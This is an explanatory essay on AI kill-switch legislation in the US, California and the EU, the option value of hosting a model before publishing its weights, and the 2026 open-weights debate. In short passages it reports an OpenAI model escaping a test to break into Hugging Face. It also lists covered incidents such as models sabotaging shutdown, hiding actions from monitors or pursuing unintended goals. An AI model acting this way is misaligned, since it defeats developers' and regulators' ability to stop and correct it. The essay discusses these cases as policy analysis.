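A law can require a company to be able to stop the AI models it runs, but it can't restore a developer's control over copies that other people have downloaded. The American shutdown bills reflect this limit and mostly leave published models alone. The developer's earlier decision about whether to publish is more important. A developer that first runs a model as a service can usually still publish it later, and may find a serious flaw while it can still withdraw the model from everyone. But waiting has drawbacks, and many people want open models because nobody can switch them off.

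### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The announcement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cites two incidents: an OpenAI model escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, and the Commerce Department "awkwardly" used an export law to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

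Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would require covered companies to be able to do four things:

- stop a model from running
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the model down.

The department would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving its users to an earlier version. The bill calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", and the measures resemble those in *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2023).

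After a "covered incident", the department could order a company to take any of the four actions. Covered incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime.

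A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights. This is sensible because investigators need the weights to find out what went wrong. But unlike in a recall, the company would keep a copy that it could restart later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

### Whom the bill would cover

A company must meet three conditions to be covered. It operates a model that took more than $100 million of computing to train, or a system that includes one. It offers the model to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. It and its affiliates together earned at least $500 million from the model in the previous calendar year.

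A developer that only publishes weights offers no such service and probably earns little from the model directly. The hospital that runs gpt-oss-20b for its own staff doesn't offer it to anyone else. Even the larger gpt-oss-120b would fall far below the training threshold. Its training took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would have cost $21 million at $10 an hour, a high estimate of the price.

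Lieu has confirmed that the bill as written wouldn't affect open-weight models. In an August interview described in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), he called them "a difficult problem" because people can change whatever they want once they have the files. He didn't rule out including these models in an alert system later.

The bill's wording could still cover an open model in one case. If a cloud company earned $500 million a year from serving Kimi K3, and K3 had cost enough to train, the company would need to be able to switch off its own K3 service. But many hosts compete to serve the same open models, so few are likely to earn that much from any one model.

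The bill might also fail to cover either of the incidents that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only companies that offer the model to others. A court might decide that the incident was no longer part of the test once the model reached Hugging Face's computers, but the bill's text doesn't settle this.

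The bill also fits Fable 5 poorly. The model had been on sale for only three days when the government acted, so it had earned nothing in the previous calendar year. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that every new model would start out exempt for this reason, and suggests counting expected revenue or the whole company's revenue. The emergency power also applies only after a covered incident. The government was worried that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards, which doesn't clearly match anything on the bill's list of covered incidents.

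The fine for defying an emergency order, up to $20 million a day, could affect companies very differently. At the maximum, a company that only just met the revenue threshold would lose a year's income from the model in 25 days. A company that earned $20 billion a year from its model would take in about $55 million a day, so it might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to obey. The bill also lets the government go to court, and a judge's order would probably matter more than the fine to a company of that size.

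As of late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't, the sponsors will have to introduce the bill again. Its prospects may be better then, because Democrats will control the House from January and Lieu will join their leadership.

### California and Europe

An earlier bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually known as SB 1047, contained a similar duty with a similar limit. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as stopping the training, and stopping the model and all its derivatives if they were "controlled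 by a developer".

That phrase matters because the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative. Without the phrase, the developer of an open-weight model would have had to be able to stop every copy, including those on other people's computers, instead of only its own. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, according to Longterm Wiki.

A separate provision of SB 1047 would have barred developers from making a model public if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Developers would also have had to describe how their tests took account of later modifications. Anyone who fine-tuned a model with enough computation, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of the new version. For smaller modifications, the original developer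 would have had to consider what other people's changes might do. The bill would not have required open-weight developers to shut down other people's copies, but they would have had to consider those copies before release.

*Article 93* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it. The article calls this a "request", but the Act elsewhere allows fines for providers that don't comply. The power can apply to models that are free to download if they are supplied in the course of a commercial activity, according to *Article 93 Power to request measures*, Springlex's annotated copy of the law.

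National authorities have a separate power over high-risk AI systems, meaning products and services in areas such as medicine or hiring. Under the European Commission's *Article 83*, they can have a system recalled or withdrawn if its provider persistently fails to correct problems such as missing documentation. Such a recall may be manageable when a company has sold a product to a few hundred known customers.

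A recall of K3 would be much harder. If the Commission requested one, Moonshot could end its European service, remove its own download page and ask holders to delete their copies, but it couldn't force them to. The Act's definition of recall, written for AI systems, covers measures that aim to get a system back or disable it, so Moonshot might satisfy the law by making a serious attempt, even if thousands of copies kept running.

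| Law | Main power or duty | What happens to copies that other people hold |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, in committee | Large providers must be able to stop models they offer as a service | Nothing, unless a large provider runs them |
| SB 1047, vetoed | Developers must be able to stop copies they control, and must not publish a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Nothing after publication |
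| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The Commission can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model | The provider can ask holders to delete them |

### Exempting the models that are hardest to stop

Mowshowitz supports the AI Kill Switch Act, but he complains that open-weight models get special treatment because they lack a kill switch, which makes them "exempt three times over". A company that can already turn off its model would have to meet new rules, report incidents and submit to checks after an emergency order, while a company that published an equally dangerous model and ran no service of its own would have none of these duties.

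Supporters of open models reasonably object that requiring developers to be able to shut down published models would amount to a ban, because no developer could comply. Mowshowitz accepts this. He also expects supporters to worry about the exemption, because Homeland Security would update the bill's definitions every year and would have to consider how developers make their weights available. A future administration could try to bring open-weight developers under the requirement without a new vote in Congress. He answers that a government that wanted to ban open models already has other ways to do it. That is probably true, though some of those ways, such as export controls, would face legal challenges.

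The complaint and the reply are both right if one law has to put the same duty on every developer. But the duty to stop a model could fall on whoever runs it. It makes little sense to exempt a company that serves K3 to thousands of customers because somebody else published the weights. A duty on whoever runs the model would leave out private copies, but it would cover much of the large-scale use.

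The developer's own duties would have to apply before publication, while it still controls every copy. A law could require testing at that stage, including of what the model can do after fine-tuning. It could also require developers to set up a way to warn holders about flaws, which may be close to what Lieu means by an alert system. If researchers found that gpt-oss-20b left drug allergies out of patients' notes, the hospital would want that warning and act on it. Like the laws above, an alert wouldn't stop a criminal.

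A testing requirement would still ban any model that failed it. Writing about another bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, Mowshowitz argues that legislators can't avoid this. A law can't both let anyone publish any model, whatever the government learns about it, and prevent catastrophes that published models might cause.

### The value of waiting

Economists studied irreversible decisions long before anyone published the weights of a language model. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, examined projects that permanently destroy something, such as clearing an old forest, which can be postponed but not undone. They showed that if better information is likely to arrive later, it can be worth waiting even when the project looks worthwhile on average. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping the choice open.

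Publishing weights is irreversible in the same way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this reason in July 2025 when he postponed the open-weight model that became gpt-oss, which OpenAI had planned to publish the following week. He said the company needed time for more safety tests. OpenAI published the model on 5 August, less than four weeks after he announced the delay.

A simple example shows how waiting can pay. The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a published model is worth 10 to the world in each of two periods, but there is a 5% chance that it has a flaw that would do 300 worth of harm once the weights were public. Publishing immediately is worth:

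10 + 10 − 0.05 × 300 = 5

The developer could instead host the model during the first period, which is worth 6 because fewer people can use it as they like. If no flaw appears, the developer publishes and the model is worth 10 in the second period. If a flaw does appear, the developer shuts the model down, and the total harm is only 20. Hosting first is worth:

6 + 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 14.5

Hosting first comes out 9.5 ahead only because the developer can still decide not to publish. If it hosted the model but was committed to publishing it in the second period whatever happened, the result would be 6 + 10 − 15 = 1, which is worse than publishing straight away. The option value in this example is therefore 14.5 − 1 = 13.5.

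#### Whether the trial reveals anything

The calculation assumes that any flaw will show up while the developer is hosting the model. If there is only a probability d that it shows up in time, hosting first is worth:

1 + 13.5d

This is more than 5 only when d is above about 30%. A short trial with ordinary customers might not reach that level, especially for a flaw that appears only after someone retrains the model. Moonshot hosted K3 for ten days, which may not have been enough. To benefit from waiting, a developer needs to look for problems during that time.

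#### Whether a rival publishes first

Waiting is also less useful if another developer publishes an equivalent model with the same flaw. The harm would then be 300 instead of 20, even if the first developer had shut its own model down. If this happens with probability q, it adds an expected harm of 0.05 × 280 × q, or 14q. Hosting first is then worth:

14.5 − 14q

| Chance that a rival publishes an equivalent (q) | Hosting first | Publishing now | Better choice |
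|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.5 | 5 | Host first |
| 25% | 11 | 5 | Host first |
| 50% | 7.5 | 5 | Host first |
| 75% | 4 | 5 | Publish now |
| 100% | 0.5 | 5 | Publish now |

Waiting is the better choice while q is below about 0.68. A developer whose model is well ahead of every open one can usually wait a few months with little risk that somebody else will publish an equivalent. If several similar models are already public, releasing another adds little risk, so its developer has much less to gain from waiting.

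But q depends on the kind of flaw. If the worry is that a model can help somebody make a weapon, a rival's model with the same skill would do similar harm. If the model leaves allergies out of patients' notes, a rival's model probably won't have that fault, even if it is just as capable. For faults like this, q stays close to zero, so waiting can be worthwhile even when there are many rivals.

Rivals can also push each other into publishing. Suppose two developers have equivalent models, and both care about the total harm. If both wait, the result is 14.5. If only one waits, it achieves only 0.5. Each would prefer to wait if it trusted the other to wait, but will publish if it thinks the other is more than 68% likely to do so. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Mowshowitz describes a general slowdown in AI development in the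 same way. A rule that made both developers wait would remove each one's fear of waiting alone.

#### Who pays for the harm

Most of the harm from a published model would fall on people other than its developer. Suppose the developer receives all of the benefits but would bear only a tenth of the 300 in harm. Publishing immediately is then worth 20 − 0.05 × 30 = 18.5 to the developer, while hosting first is worth 14.5 if it has to bear the whole cost of a shutdown. It would publish immediately, although the world as a whole would be better off if it waited.

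Real developers don't receive all the benefits of an open model either, and many give up revenue by publishing, so the bias could go in either direction. A company that earns a lot from its hosted service may wait too long to publish, or never publish, even after the model has turned out to be safe.

### When being impossible to withdraw is an advantage

For many users, the main attraction of an open-weight model is that its developer can't withdraw it, though the example counts this only as a drawback. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports both the complaint that a developer can't revoke access to published weights and the reply from supporters, who consider it a strength that no single company can control who uses a model or how.

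One benefit of open weights is continuity. The hospital's copy of gpt-oss-20b will keep working as long as the hospital has a computer to run it. A company that builds its business on a hosted model can lose it because the developer retires it, raises the price, goes bankrupt or receives a government order, as happened when Anthropic suspended Fable 5. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, mentions that suspension as a reason for technology companies to fear that the government might restrict open models too.

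Independence is a broader version of the same benefit. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that an open-weight model is the only kind a user can truly own. Companies grant temporary access to closed models, under rules they can change. If AI becomes essential to most work, he thinks owning a model could determine whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". The same concern applies to governments. If European officials had been using a model on their own servers instead of Fable 5, that model would have been beyond the US government's reach.

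Open weights also help researchers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can study and modify open models more freely than closed ones. Permanent access also lets other researchers repeat an experiment on the same model years later, which they can't do if the experiment used a hosted model that has since been retired.

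One argument for open weights is that closed models refuse some of the work defenders need to do. Hugging Face said it had to use a Chinese open model for its own defence because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). A developer can solve this by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But those defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks in June, and some lost it for longer. An organisation under attack has good reason to want a model that nobody can turn off during the attack.

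Some of these benefits are possible even if the developer can disable the model. A hospital could keep its notes private, and a researcher could examine the weights, using a copy with an expiring key. Continuity and independence require a copy that the developer can't disable, because a court or a government can make the developer disable any copy it is able to. A developer could promise never to use this power, but it could break the promise, or a government could force it to.

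Suppose that in the earlier example people gain an extra b in each period because nobody can take the published model away. Publishing immediately is then worth 5 + 2b. Hosting first is worth 14.5 + 0.95b, because the extra benefit starts one period later and only if no flaw appears. Publishing immediately is better when b is above about 9, which would nearly double the value of having the model in each period.

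Waiting mostly postpones these benefits, which is why b has to be so large. This reasoning holds only if the developer eventually publishes. A government might ban publication in the meantime, or the hosted service might become too profitable to undermine. Users have some reason to distrust a developer that says it will publish later, and they may prefer a model they can download today. A developer could make its promise more believable by announcing a date and saying which test results would make it cancel.

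### The 2026 debate

On 24 July 2026, the day after the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face. They were responding mainly to pressure on Chinese models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary had said the White House could sanction Chinese laboratories that publish weights. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had considered putting several of these laboratories on a list that would have required American companies to get a licence to use their models.

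The letter concedes that weights are "beyond the original developer's control" once released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but argues that prohibition is the wrong response. It says open models let customers avoid depending on one supplier and let many more people look for weaknesses. Relying on a few closed models, it argues, creates single points of failure, because attackers can break into them and they can fail in ways outsiders can't see. The letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

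By August the signatories of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) included OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, and Microsoft later counted more than 270. Many of them have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that these models run on, and cloud companies earn money by hosting them. Mowshowitz thinks that companies gave up nothing by signing and that the letter had hardly any content. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that declined to sign. It also has a commercial interest, because it sells access to closed models.

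Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. In a statement published by Anthropic, he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thinks barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the people he worries about are unlikely to run legitimate American businesses. But he writes that open models may pose a higher risk than closed ones, partly because nobody can withdraw their weights. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

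Amodei also disputes the letter's claim about defence. He thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and gives biology as an example because vaccines are slow to produce. He wants testing before release to settle such questions.

OpenAI's position is somewhere between the letter and Anthropic's statement. Two days before the letter, Axios reported that both laboratories were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly. OpenAI then signed the letter. These positions are compatible, because the letter doesn't rule out every restriction, but OpenAI hasn't explained how its framework would treat an open model that failed an evaluation.

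The letter favours rigorous evaluation and "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", but it also leaves open whether a laboratory test can demonstrate a harm or the harm has to happen first. The signatories might accept much of what Amodei proposes if a test is enough. If the harm has to happen first, the protection will arrive after people have downloaded the model that caused it. That delay might be tolerable for a closed model, because the developer could still withdraw it.

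Alexander would still wait before trying to ban open models. He expects them to become dangerous enough for governments to restrict them, but he thinks that attempting a ban now would use up political support and fail. He thinks governments rarely prepare for disasters but react strongly once one has begun. He expects the first serious misuse to be limited, perhaps some very expensive hacking or a slightly deadlier poisoning campaign, and to lead to a ban before models become far more dangerous.

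A ban at that point couldn't remove the models already in circulation, but it would keep out later, stronger ones. The surviving copies would be of the model that caused the limited disaster, so they weaken Alexander's argument less than it might seem. His plan depends on a small disaster coming first, and on nobody being able to make the surviving models much more dangerous by retraining them. He acknowledges that biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning.

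Testing before release doesn't rely on that kind of luck, but it works only if the important developers take part. Amodei says it would have to include China, which he thinks is possible for biological weapons because China would also be at risk. Until there is such an agreement, an American law could delay or block a successor to gpt-oss but not a successor to K3.
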